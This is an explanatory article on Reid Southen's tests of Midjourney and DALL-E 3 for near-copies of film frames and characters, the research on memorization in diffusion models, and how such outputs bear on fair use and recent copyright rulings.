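# Reid Southen's argument that image generators copy: memorization, fair use and liability

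## Southen's tests of Midjourney and the argument he drew from them

Reid Southen is a film concept artist and illustrator from Grand Blanc, Michigan, who argues that AI image generators copy the works in their training data. According to ICON13's *Reid Southen*, a speaker page for a 2026 illustration conference, his credits include *The Matrix Resurrections*, *The Hunger Games*, *The Woman King* and projects for Marvel and DC. He has publicly criticized generative AI since 2022. His best-known evidence comes from December 2023, when his prompts to Midjourney, a subscription image generator, produced pictures almost identical to frames from well-known films. He published the results in January 2024 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. People still disagree about what such pictures show about how image generators work, and about how copyright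 law should treat the pictures.

### Image generators and fair use

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers first collect a very large number of captioned images, the training data. Most generators in 2023 used a method called diffusion, in which a program adds random noise to a training image and the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the next estimate will be a little better. After many rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt, until a picture appears. Each run normally starts from different noise, so the same prompt usually gives different pictures.

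A model trained in this way can learn general features, such as how film stills tend to be lit and framed, and combine them in a new picture. It can also retain enough about one training image to produce a near-copy. Researchers call this retention memorization. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs the memorized image.

Copyright law generally reserves copying to the owner of a work. Fair use is the United States defence that permits some copying without a licence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh:

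- Purpose and character of the use: a commercial purpose weighs against the copier, while a transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, weighs in the copier's favour.
- Nature of the copied work: creative works such as films enjoy stronger protection than factual ones.
- Amount taken: courts ask how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was.
- Effect on the market: harm to the sales or licensing value of the original weighs against the copier.

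AI companies rely mostly on the fair use factor of purpose and character, describing training as a kind of learning and therefore as transformative. Charlesworth (2025) argues that all four factors weigh against them.

### The tests

Midjourney released a trial version of its sixth model, V6, on 21 December 2023. A user named Vitor de Lucca entered the prompt "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screens from movie, movie scene" and received a picture that differed from a shot in the film mainly in lighting and colour. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) credits the image to de Lucca and the video comparing it with the film to Southen. Southen agreed with this in a June 2025 interview with Plunkett, *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*, saying that someone had sent him the post and that he laid the picture over the original frame.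 The match convinced him that Midjourney had "trained on this exact image". Marcus, in his first post about it, wrote as if Southen had made the discovery alone. Southen did later repeat the result himself. According to the New York Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *We Asked A.I. to Create the Joker. It Generated a Copyrighted Image*, he asked Midjourney for Phoenix's Joker and got a nearly identical frame within seconds.

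Southen's next prompts named other films. According to The Decoder, each consisted of a title, perhaps the year, and a tag such as "movie scene". He obtained close matches to shots from *Avengers: Infinity War* and other films and games, as well as recognizable Simpsons characters. Some pictures that he and other users posted differed from the films in camera angle or posture, and some showed superheroes in scenes that no film contains. These are weaker evidence that the model copied a particular image than a near-copy of a frame is, because a familiar character in a new pose could draw on thousands of training images.

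Marcus had contacted Southen almost at once, and he suggested taking the names out of the prompts. They had a precedent in the lawsuit The New York Times had just filed against OpenAI, in which the newspaper's lawyers obtained near-verbatim articles by entering only the opening words. None of these prompts named a character or a film, but "videogame hedgehog" produced Sega's Sonic, and other descriptions produced Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian.

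They then tried to get whole frames without naming a title. The prompt "popular movie screencap" produced Iron Man in a familiar pose. Eventually they needed only the word "screencap" and routine settings. Southen told Plunkett that this one word could return images from dozens of properties owned by different studios, some very close to existing frames.

Southen considers the results for *Dune* and the video game *The Last of Us Part II* the worst. For these, the prompt produced basically the same composition on every run, which he observed a user would normally see only after giving the model the image as input. This repetition is better evidence of memorization than one striking match, because different starting noise ought to produce different pictures. Southen did not say how many runs he made.

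The last group of tests used DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, through Microsoft's Bing. It too produced trademarked characters that the prompts had not named, and the prompt "animated toys" produced a scene full of characters from Pixar's *Toy Story*. That picture was already circulating by 30 December, when Werdmuller (2023) linked to it in *Things are about to get a lot worse for Generative AI*. The pair reported close likenesses of characters from DALL-E 3, while the matches with particular film frames came from Midjourney.

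Marcus and Southen published the whole series in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in an article titled *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They coined the term "plagiaristic outputs" for near-verbatim results that people would call plagiarism if a human had made them. They reported that in two weeks they had found "hundreds of examples" of recognizable characters from films and games. According to a note at the end of the article, Southen conceived the investigation and elicited all the images, while Marcus wrote the first draft and helped guide some of the experiments.

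Southen says Midjourney banned him within twelve hours of his first posts and wiped his history. He opened further accounts to finish the work and lost those as well, three bans in all, without an explanation or a refund. Marcus took the first ban as "consciousness of guilt", but it is weak evidence of that, since a company might remove a hostile tester whatever its training data contained. The deletion also removed the obvious record for counting the runs that produced nothing remarkable.

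### The argument in steps

Southen has not published his case as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Image generators produce near-copies of film frames and recognizable characters, sometimes when the user has named neither. Southen states this himself, and he and Marcus state it jointly.
2. The copied works were therefore in the training data. Southen says so without qualification about the Joker frame. Jointly, he and Marcus call training on copyrighted material "all but certain".
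3. The model therefore retains particular works and has learned more than a style. This is an inference from their evidence, and from Southen's use of the word "regurgitation".
4. The claim that training involves learning and no copying is therefore false, and the fair use defence is weaker for it. This link is also inferred. The two men do doubt the defence, but on other grounds.
5. Users therefore risk infringing without knowing it, and developers should document their training data, license it, and obtain artists' consent. Marcus and Southen state this jointly.

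Their arguments against fair use are commercial. Together they point out that a single user might defend one picture as satire or as private, noncommercial use, and they question whether a company selling subscriptions on a large scale could make the same defense. Southen added, in posts that The Decoder reported, that artists would be competing with their own work in the same market and that AI "knockoffs" of Marvel material would confuse consumers. Both points could hold even if the model stored none of the images it was trained on.

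Southen does not explicitly set "learning" against "storing" in either the IEEE Spectrum article or the 2025 interview. He comes closest when he charges, in a line quoted by The Decoder, that Midjourney can create "exact copies of copyrighted IP, as well as infinite derivatives". That describes the model's output but leaves open what the model contains. Marcus and Southen are careful on this point in their joint article, writing that large neural networks "are not databases" from which someone could delete an offending record, and that such networks break information into many small distributed pieces. A model could still retain a picture in that scattered form, but the passage hardly suggests that it stores film stills as separate files. Others make the claim more bluntly, including Alex Reisner, who wrote in The Atlantic that language models do not learn but copy. Sag quotes that line in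 *The Fallacy of Compression* to dispute it, and considers the underlying description of training as compression technically accurate but thoroughly misleading.

### Whether he got copies because he asked for them

Many of Southen's most exact matches came from prompts that named the film, and an obvious reply is that he asked for them. In DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023), Eugene van der Watt asked whether Southen would complain to Xerox if someone photocopied his work, or blame the person operating the machine.

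Naming the film in the prompt does not weaken the evidence about what the training data contained. De Lucca and Southen supplied a title, an actor's name and a year, which do not specify the position of Phoenix's head or the background behind him, so that detail had to come from Midjourney. Someone using a photocopier, by contrast, has to supply the picture. Marcus and Southen draw a similar contrast with a drawing program, which holds nobody's artwork until a user imports some.

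Southen and Marcus need the prompts without names to support their claim that users may infringe by accident. Those prompts vary in how open they are. "Videogame plumber" names nobody, but most people who know video games would answer "Mario", so a picture of Mario is arguably a correct response. "Screencap" doesn't specify a film, but people use the word for stills from films and television, so a user who types it is asking for something that looks like a frame from an existing production, if not a particular one. "Animated toys" is the best of the published examples, because a person could easily want toys that belong to no studio.

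It is also the prompt that travelled least well. In January 2024 Avram Piltch, who had been in touch with the pair while they were writing, tried several of their prompts and some of his own on six services for Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*. His results with four prompts that named no character were these:

| Service | "Animated toys" | "Video game plumber" | "Video game hedgehog" | "Outer space bounty hunter" |
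|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story* in one image | Mario | Sonic | Boba Fett in one of four images |
| Bing (DALL-E 3) | R2-D2 and some near-likenesses | Mario | Sonic | No match in numerous tries |
| ChatGPT 4 (DALL-E 3) | Generic toys | Mario | Sonic | Generic figures |
| Google SGE | Mostly original-looking toys, some Lego figures | Mario | Sonic and other hedgehogs | Boba Fett |
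| Meta AI | Original-looking toys | People dressed as Mario or Luigi | A real hedgehog | One vague likeness |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Unrecognizable toys | Mario | A real hedgehog | No match |

Piltch's trial confirms that the effect was real and not limited to Southen's account or to Midjourney, though it was uneven. For the plumber, the prompt with the most obvious answer, all six services produced a studio's character or at least the character's costume. The more open request for toys gave clear matches on only two. Bing and ChatGPT gave different results although both ran DALL-E 3, so the outcome depended on the surrounding product as well as on the model. ChatGPT refused to draw Mickey Mouse by name and then drew Mario from a description. Piltch was looking for characters and did not test for near-copies of particular frames.

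### What a match reveals about the training data

A near-copy of a film shot is strong evidence that the shot was in the training data. A system that had never processed the shot would be very unlikely to reproduce its pose, framing and background by chance, let alone to do so for one film after another. There was also independent evidence in a Forbes interview that Marcus and Southen quote. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, was asked whether the company had sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright. He answered "No", and added that there was no real way to gather a hundred million images and know where they came from.

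The tests make it close to certain that Midjourney trained on copyrighted images from these productions, but they do not establish that it trained on the films themselves. The same frame can appear in a film, its trailers, press kits, reviews, posters and fans' screenshots. Marcus and Southen note that one of the pictures they showed among their film frames matched a photograph from a Hot Toys shoot rather than any film. A match with a shot from a trailer would identify the trailer, or something taken from it, as the source only if the shot had been cut from the finished film.

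Images of characters are even harder to trace to a source. A recognizable Mario shows that the training data included pictures of Mario, but those may have been game art, merchandise or fan drawings. The people in plumber costumes produced by Meta's image generator seem more likely to come from costume photographs than from anything Nintendo drew.

An output also cannot show whether the developer had a licence. Marcus and Southen concede that they do not know how much of Midjourney's material was unlicensed, and only suspect that some of it was. Southen was less guarded on X, where he accused the company of "illegally using copyrighted IP without a license". The pictures alone cannot prove that accusation, although Holz's answer makes it much more plausible.

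### Existence proofs without a denominator

Marcus and Southen describe near-verbatim outputs as "existence proofs", a mathematical term for a demonstration that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. One black swan, for example, proves that black swans exist. They state that their examples do not directly show how often plagiaristic outputs occur, or under what circumstances.

The article doesn't give enough information to calculate a rate of near-copying, because it reports "hundreds of examples" but not how many pictures were generated. If there were 300 near-copies, to take a hypothetical figure, the rate would be 30 per cent for 1,000 pictures and 1 per cent for 30,000. The "hundreds" also count recognizable characters, without separating out the near-copies of frames.

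Even if we knew how many pictures Southen generated, the resulting rate of copying would describe his search and not normal use. When a phrase worked he pursued it, often at three in the morning, because he expected the trial version to disappear after the holidays. Software testers often work this way, and it is a sensible way to find out whether a fault exists. His search is also difficult to repeat exactly, because outputs vary from run to run and the companies could change their systems in the meantime. One user showed DALL-E 3 first drawing C-3PO from a prompt and later refusing the same prompt. Marcus and Southen say, however, that users reproduced the general pattern within two days of their first report, with other trademarks and in other languages.

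The choice of famous films biases the sample further. Southen told Plunkett that his ultimate goal was to get the studios' attention, especially Disney's, which gave him good reason to concentrate on their most valuable properties. Many copies of stills from such films circulate online. The Decoder attributed the Joker match to overfitting, in which repeated and intensive training on the same data leads a model to produce outputs almost identical to it, and judged the effect less likely for little-known subjects such as stock photographs. If that is right, a frame from *Avengers: Infinity War* is close to a worst case, and the results do not necessarily apply to an illustrator whose picture appeared online once.

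The tests are also biased in the other direction, as Marcus and Southen rightly note, because a tester can only report the copies he recognizes. They quote a user on X who said that everyone knows Mario, but that nobody would recognize an obscure wildlife photographer's picture of an otter leaping from the water. Their one example of a less obvious copy is second-hand. Someone's friend asked for a man smoking in the style of the 1960s and used the result in a video, unaware that it nearly duplicated a Getty photograph of Paul McCartney. Even that copy came to light because somebody knew the photograph. Southen could have missed near-copies of unknown work in his own tests, so his sample cannot supply an upper limit on the problem or an average.

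## Whether near-copies show that a model stores its training images

The near-copies that Southen obtained show that film images affected Midjourney's weights, but not how much of each image the weights retain. A model might store all of its training images, store only some of them, or store none and learn only general features such as style. The training process gives good reason to expect that the amount retained differs from one image to the next.

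### How a model comes to memorize an image

The noisy image x′ that a diffusion model receives in training is a weighted mix of a training image x and random noise ε. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write it as

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a is 1 for a clean image and 0 for pure noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's estimate of the noise and the true noise. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the image, so estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture.

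When the input is very noisy, many different pictures could have produced it. The estimate with the smallest average error is therefore a blend of the training images that fit the input and the caption. Thousands of images may have "dog" in their captions, and their blend is a vague dog that can sharpen into many different dogs as the model removes the noise. If only one photograph goes with the caption "Ann Graham Lotz", the best estimate is that photograph, including its background.

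Duplicates strengthen this effect. An image that occurs 100 times in the training data contributes 100 times as much to the total error as an image that occurs once, so fitting it closely reduces the total far more. A larger model can also fit more details specific to a single image.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a model that met its training objective perfectly would inevitably reproduce its training data. To find out why this rarely happens, they trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The models produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per image, which means about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and almost 10 million for the largest set. A developer who stops training between those two points gets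 a model that produces new images instead of copies.

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, found a similar transition with photographs of many subjects. Models trained on the smallest sets produced almost only copies. The share of copies fell to zero as the sets grew, though larger models needed larger sets to reach zero. The researchers correctly predicted from the smaller models that a larger one trained on 250,000 images would output no copies.

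Neither experiment used captions or deliberately repeated images, but commercial training data contains both captions and repeated images. A typical picture among hundreds of millions should therefore have little effect of its own on the model, while a film still that hundreds of websites have reposted under the film's title is a good candidate for memorization.

### What extraction studies have found

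The standard measurement concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model whose training images are public, so researchers can check a suspected copy against its original. Nasr and colleagues picked the 350,000 most duplicated training images, where copying was most likely, and entered each image's caption 500 times, generating 175 million pictures. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 results were nearly identical to one another. This test systematically applies the clue Southen noticed when his *Dune* prompt kept returning the same composition.

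They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They counted a picture as a copy if its pixels typically differed from the matching pixels in a training image by 0.15 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found 94 copies this way and raised the total to 109 by checking by eye. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Of the extracted images, 58 per cent were photographs of a recognizable person, and 35 per cent carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

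The study found copies of 109 of the 350,000 images it tested, or about one in 3,200. One court filing instead divided the 109 copies by all 175 million generated pictures, which makes copying look 500 times rarer. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the study, calls that "just wrong", because generating 500 pictures was part of the method for testing each image. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he also warns lawyers against treating one in 3,200 as a general rate. His team was looking for leaks of private information and wanted a minimum that nobody could dispute, so its strict test missed looser copies. But the 350,000 images were the most duplicated of 160 million, and ordinary images are presumably much harder to extract.

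The same team extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many weights as Stable Diffusion. The two models' results can't be compared directly, because the top 1,000 are a more extreme selection than the top 350,000. In a more informative test, the researchers tried images unusual for the training set and extracted 3 out of 500 from Imagen but none out of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three occurred only once in Imagen's training data, so a model can memorize an image without duplicates. The team attributed the difference between the models to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller training set.

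A match can also arise by chance if the picture is simple enough. Nasr and colleagues found that almost all the apparent copies from small models trained on tiny images were blue skies and green landscapes. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) raises the same problem for language models and proposes a control that requires a model to be more likely to produce a training text than comparable texts outside the training data. Film frames are too detailed for chance matches to be a serious worry.

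Developers have since begun to remove duplicates before training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that newer models trained on such data copy whole images much less often. Partial copies have been more persistent. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image while one part varies. Webster extracted training images from models including Midjourney's fourth version. Many templates come from online shops, which show the same person in the same pose wearing hundreds of different printed T-shirts. A program that looks for duplicates can miss these pictures because no two are exactly alike.

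Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, looked for copied templates without using the training data. They collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, added words such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 67 copied templates, from 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. They also found copied elements, to a lesser extent, in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, but did not give a rate for these newer models.

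Their success rate is far higher than one in 3,200, but a reused background or mannequin is a much weaker match than a whole photograph. The team also found the phrases in fewer than 0.2 per cent of 7.13 million prompts that people had entered into Midjourney. When the researchers ran 35 short prompts that real users of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had written with these phrases, 15 produced a known template. Accidental copying therefore happens, and it is concentrated in particular kinds of request.

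Some newer image generators use autoregressive models instead of diffusion. These models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports the extraction of up to 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. The researchers gave the model part of each image to complete, which is a much bigger hint than a caption, so the high yield cannot show that autoregressive models memorize more than diffusion models do. It does show that memorization also occurs in models that don't use diffusion.

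### Twenty-two bytes per image

A simple calculation limits how much a model can store. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights and, by Nasr and colleagues' count, 160 million training images. At the usual four bytes per weight, the weights take up about 3.56 billion bytes:

3,560,000,000 bytes ÷ 160,000,000 images ≈ 22 bytes per image

Twenty-two bytes can hold the words "a cat on a red blanket". An uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, more than 35,000 times as much. Even if it were compressed heavily to, say, 20,000 bytes, it would be about 900 times too large. The model therefore cannot contain a recognizable copy of every training image.

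The calculation gives only an average, and training does not divide capacity equally among images. At 20,000 bytes each, the 109 extracted images would need about 2.2 million bytes, or 0.06 per cent of the weights. If the whole model were used to store images of that size, it could hold 178,000 of them, about 0.1 per cent of the training set.

These figures are rough because a model does not store pictures as separate files. Once it has learned what faces and jackets generally look like, it needs to store only the details that distinguish one portrait from others, which may take far less than 20,000 bytes. The number of memorized images could be almost anywhere from the hundred or so that researchers have found to a small fraction of the training set.

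### Whether a memorized work is in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), a computer scientist and a law professor, make the strongest case that memorized works are in the model. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, they say a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when someone can get a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it out of the model. The model acquires this capacity during training, so a prompt that later makes it regurgitate the copy reveals the memorization but can't cause it.

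The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" doesn't contain the details of the picture, and neither does the Joker prompt, so those details have to come from the weights. Carlini concludes that the model must have the picture "somewhere internally stored". This answers the view that copying happens only when a user writes the right prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen made that point with a joke that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the number into English, you can find any newspaper article you like, so The New York Times might as well sue the toothpick company. The comparison fails because, to read an article off a toothpick, you have to put the whole article into the measuring instructions.

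AI companies often reply that a model contains only patterns or statistical correlations. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree, but observe that a detailed enough pattern can describe one specific image perfectly. Their position is compatible with Marcus and Southen's remark that neural networks "are not databases", which is about how a network holds information, not whether it can reproduce a picture.

Cooper and Grimmelmann then argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under United States law, which defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. They do not say that such a copy is unlawful, and they stress that much of what a model learns is not memorization.

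The popular comparison between models and compressed files goes further. Sag objects that an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, by rules its designers chose in advance, and leaves something listeners accept as the song. Memorization, by contrast, is uneven, and nobody can predict in detail which works a model will retain. Proof that a model has memorized one work therefore does not show that it has memorized the others. Sag is right, and the bytes-per-image calculation supports him, but his objection does not apply to the claim that a model stores the particular works people have extracted from it.

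In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but deny that this alone makes it a copy. Standard software can open a PDF without knowing what is in it, whereas researchers who extract training data choose their prompts carefully and often start with the caption or part of the work. The paper compares this extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with specialist techniques and prior knowledge of its contents. It adds that an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has is arguably not a copy either, though it holds all the same information as the unencrypted file.

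This objection is stronger when the user supplies more of the image. It works well against experiments in which the model receives half a picture and fills in the rest. It is much weaker against Yarkoni and colleagues' product phrases or Southen's one-word prompt "screencap", since anyone might type these without having seen the original. Roi Livni worked on both the T-shirt experiments and the paper by Haviv and colleagues. That paper suggests that the extracted stock elements, such as a generic mannequin, are probably too functional for copyright to protect.

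Haviv and colleagues also show that a picture may infringe copyright even if it matches no training image. For example, a picture of Super Mario in a new pose may infringe because copyright protects the character. Many of Southen's results are of this kind, and they may matter a great deal in court even though they are weak evidence that the model stores its training images.

### Two judgments in November 2025

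Two European courts ruled on the storage question within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the photograph agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

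Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store Getty's photographs and never had. She found that the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Getty also argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved unlawful copying, even if it stored none of the photographs, but the judge rejected that reading of the statute.

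The Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT returned the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models stored no specific training data and that users were responsible for the output. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for coincidence and concluded that the models had memorized them. It held that this memorization was reproduction under German and European law, even though the lyrics existed in the model only as numerical values. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copying works for analysis but not keeping them in the model.

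The courts applied different laws, but much of their disagreement stems from differences in the evidence. GEMA named nine works and showed the model reproducing each one. Getty did not try to prove that the weights held particular photographs, and Carlini notes that his team's extractions from Stable Diffusion included none of Getty's pictures. The London finding is therefore reasonable for the works in the case, but it is too broad as a general description of Stable Diffusion, whose weights hold enough to reproduce the Lotz portrait and about a hundred other images.

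Neither judgment is likely to be final. In November 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

The evidence supports the claim that image models store some of the works in their training data. The extracted photographs show that models store more than style, but 22 bytes per training image is too little to store every work. Southen's closest matches, such as the Joker frame, are very probably among the stored works, because models are more likely to store images that are widely reposted and distinctively captioned. For a less familiar work, the same conclusion would need evidence that a model can reproduce it.

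## What near-copies mean for the fair use defence

Even if a model has memorized a film frame and reproduces it, the copying may still be lawful in the United States, because fair use can excuse it. An AI developer may make copies at three points, and a court can reach a different answer for each:

- Training: the developer collects works and copies them in order to adjust the model's weights.
- Weights: if the model has memorized a work, the weights may themselves be a copy of it.
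- Output: the model gives a user a copy of the work, or something close to one.

Southen's closest matches are evidence of copying at all three points. To defeat the fair use defence for training, however, he must also show that copies in the output make the training unfair. American judges and scholars disagree about whether they do.

### How a near-copy could weaken the defence

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them. Near-copies make it harder to argue that training is transformative, because they serve much the same purpose as the originals. They also bear on market harm, since someone who can get a *Joker* still from Midjourney has less reason to license one from the studio.

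On market effects, Southen wrote that artists would be competing with their own work. Marcus and Southen add that Midjourney charges subscription fees and "could be seen as competing with the studios". They write "as non lawyers" and mostly leave the legal analysis to others.

Southen also told Plunkett in 2025 that his income had fallen by more than half in two years, and that he expected job displacement to continue however the lawsuits turned out. But a studio can generate concept art instead of hiring him without copying any of his pictures. Near-copies can't explain that loss of income, so it counts against fair use only if copyright law recognizes harm from competition in general.

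An AI company may offer artists an opt-out to keep their goodwill or to avoid a lawsuit. The offer is therefore weak evidence for the argument, sometimes made by opponents of AI training, that a company sure of its fair use defence would not need one. The Supreme Court rejected a similar inference in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which a rap group had asked permission before parodying a song. The Court said the request might simply have been an attempt to avoid litigation. News publishers suing OpenAI make a better argument about opt-outs. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they say that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, so an owner's failure to object is not permission.

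### The New York Times exhibits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, a few days after Southen's first tests. Its exhibits showed output from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with words that matched Times articles in red. Marcus and Southen thought the lawsuit "arguably makes a good case" that such outputs infringe copyright. They found the prompts that gave only an article's opening words especially compelling, because these didn't name the newspaper, and they likened them to their own prompts that left out film titles and characters' names.

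A user who types in the opening words of a newspaper article is supplying part of the article and probably already has a copy. The prompt "animated toys" contains nothing from *Toy Story*, so it is better evidence that an innocent user could receive protected material. But the newspaper's exhibits are better evidence of memorization, because a long word-for-word match is harder to explain without memorization than a familiar character in a new pose is.

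OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the New York Times had obtained the passages unfairly. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation" and says people do not use ChatGPT this way. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert examined 20 million ChatGPT conversations and counted 24 verbatim reproductions. The company says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

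That is about 1.2 instances per million conversations, which is good evidence that ordinary users rarely receive verbatim articles. But most conversations have nothing to do with news, so the rate among people who ask for an article could be much higher. Even a low rate can also produce a fair number of copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, and if each had one conversation, the same rate would give about 1,200 verbatim reproductions a week.

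The figure is also poor evidence of how much the model has memorized, because OpenAI added a filter to block regurgitation of books and news articles. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before that filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Those logs should better show what the model itself tends to return.

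On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The publishers' motion covers only training. They argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose the articles already served, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without those articles. If Stein accepts this, the publishers could win on training even if ChatGPT rarely repeats an article.

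The motions were still undecided on 11 November. By then, Stein had allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. Midjourney and the video-generation company Runway backed OpenAI, presumably because a ruling on text would affect their own defence. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a decision was expected within months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

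### Two rulings without infringing output

OpenAI relies heavily on two June 2025 decisions by federal judges in California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued the developer of the language model Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning purchased books for a permanent digital library were fair use, but keeping pirated books in that library was not, as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains.

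*Bartz* is a serious problem for the view that memorization alone defeats fair use. Alsup assumed for his ruling that Claude's models had memorized the authors' books almost verbatim, and he still found the training fair. His reasoning depended on the fact that the authors did not claim Claude had given users infringing copies. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup added that the authors would have "a different case" if users had seen infringing output.

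In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta over the training of its Llama models. Even with prompts designed for extraction, experts could get Llama to return no more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria thought a model could still harm the market for books by flooding it with competing works, a theory called market dilution, but the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes his prediction that with better evidence of market effects "the plaintiffs will often win".

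The judges therefore disagree about the kind of lost income Southen describes. According to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*, Alsup rejected the idea that competition from non-infringing AI material counts as market harm, while Chhabria accepted it. They had little to decide on regurgitation because neither group of authors claimed that the outputs were substantially similar to their books (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). Film studios with near-identical frames could therefore argue that the rulings do not cover their situation. Axios reports that the Times distinguishes its own case differently, arguing that those authors did not show that AI outputs competed with their work.

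A developer can also lose without any near-copies in its output. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. The search engine answered queries by identifying court opinions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the trial judge had called the use "not transformative" because Ross took the headnotes to build a competing research tool.

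The appeals court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in pending cases almost immediately. Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI on fair use, called the decision "a Disservice to Fair Use" in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The ruling suggests that Southen's evidence is not essential to defeating the defence, because a direct competitor may lose because of what it built, even if its product does not repeat anything.

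### Whether output should count against training

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, argues that courts should ignore near-copies when judging training. The department relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that fair use requires an analysis of the specific use that a plaintiff challenges. The department argues that training and output are separate uses, so a few "anomalous" reproductions should not affect whether training is transformative. Training by itself shows nothing to the public and so cannot replace a work in its market.

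The department also argues against market dilution, citing the law professor Edward Lee, who says that outputs that copy no protected elements of a work cannot cause the relevant kind of harm just because they belong to the same genre. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the department argues that if dilution counted, she would have owed him money whenever she published. This is a good reply to a general complaint about competition, but it does not address Southen's near-copies, because Didion did not publish the stories she typed out.

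The best precedent for the fair use defence is less helpful than it appears. When Google scanned millions of books for a search engine, an appeals court considered the search function, the short extracts shown to users and the libraries' downloads separately, and approved all three. But it approved the extracts partly because Google had designed them so that they couldn't substitute for the book.

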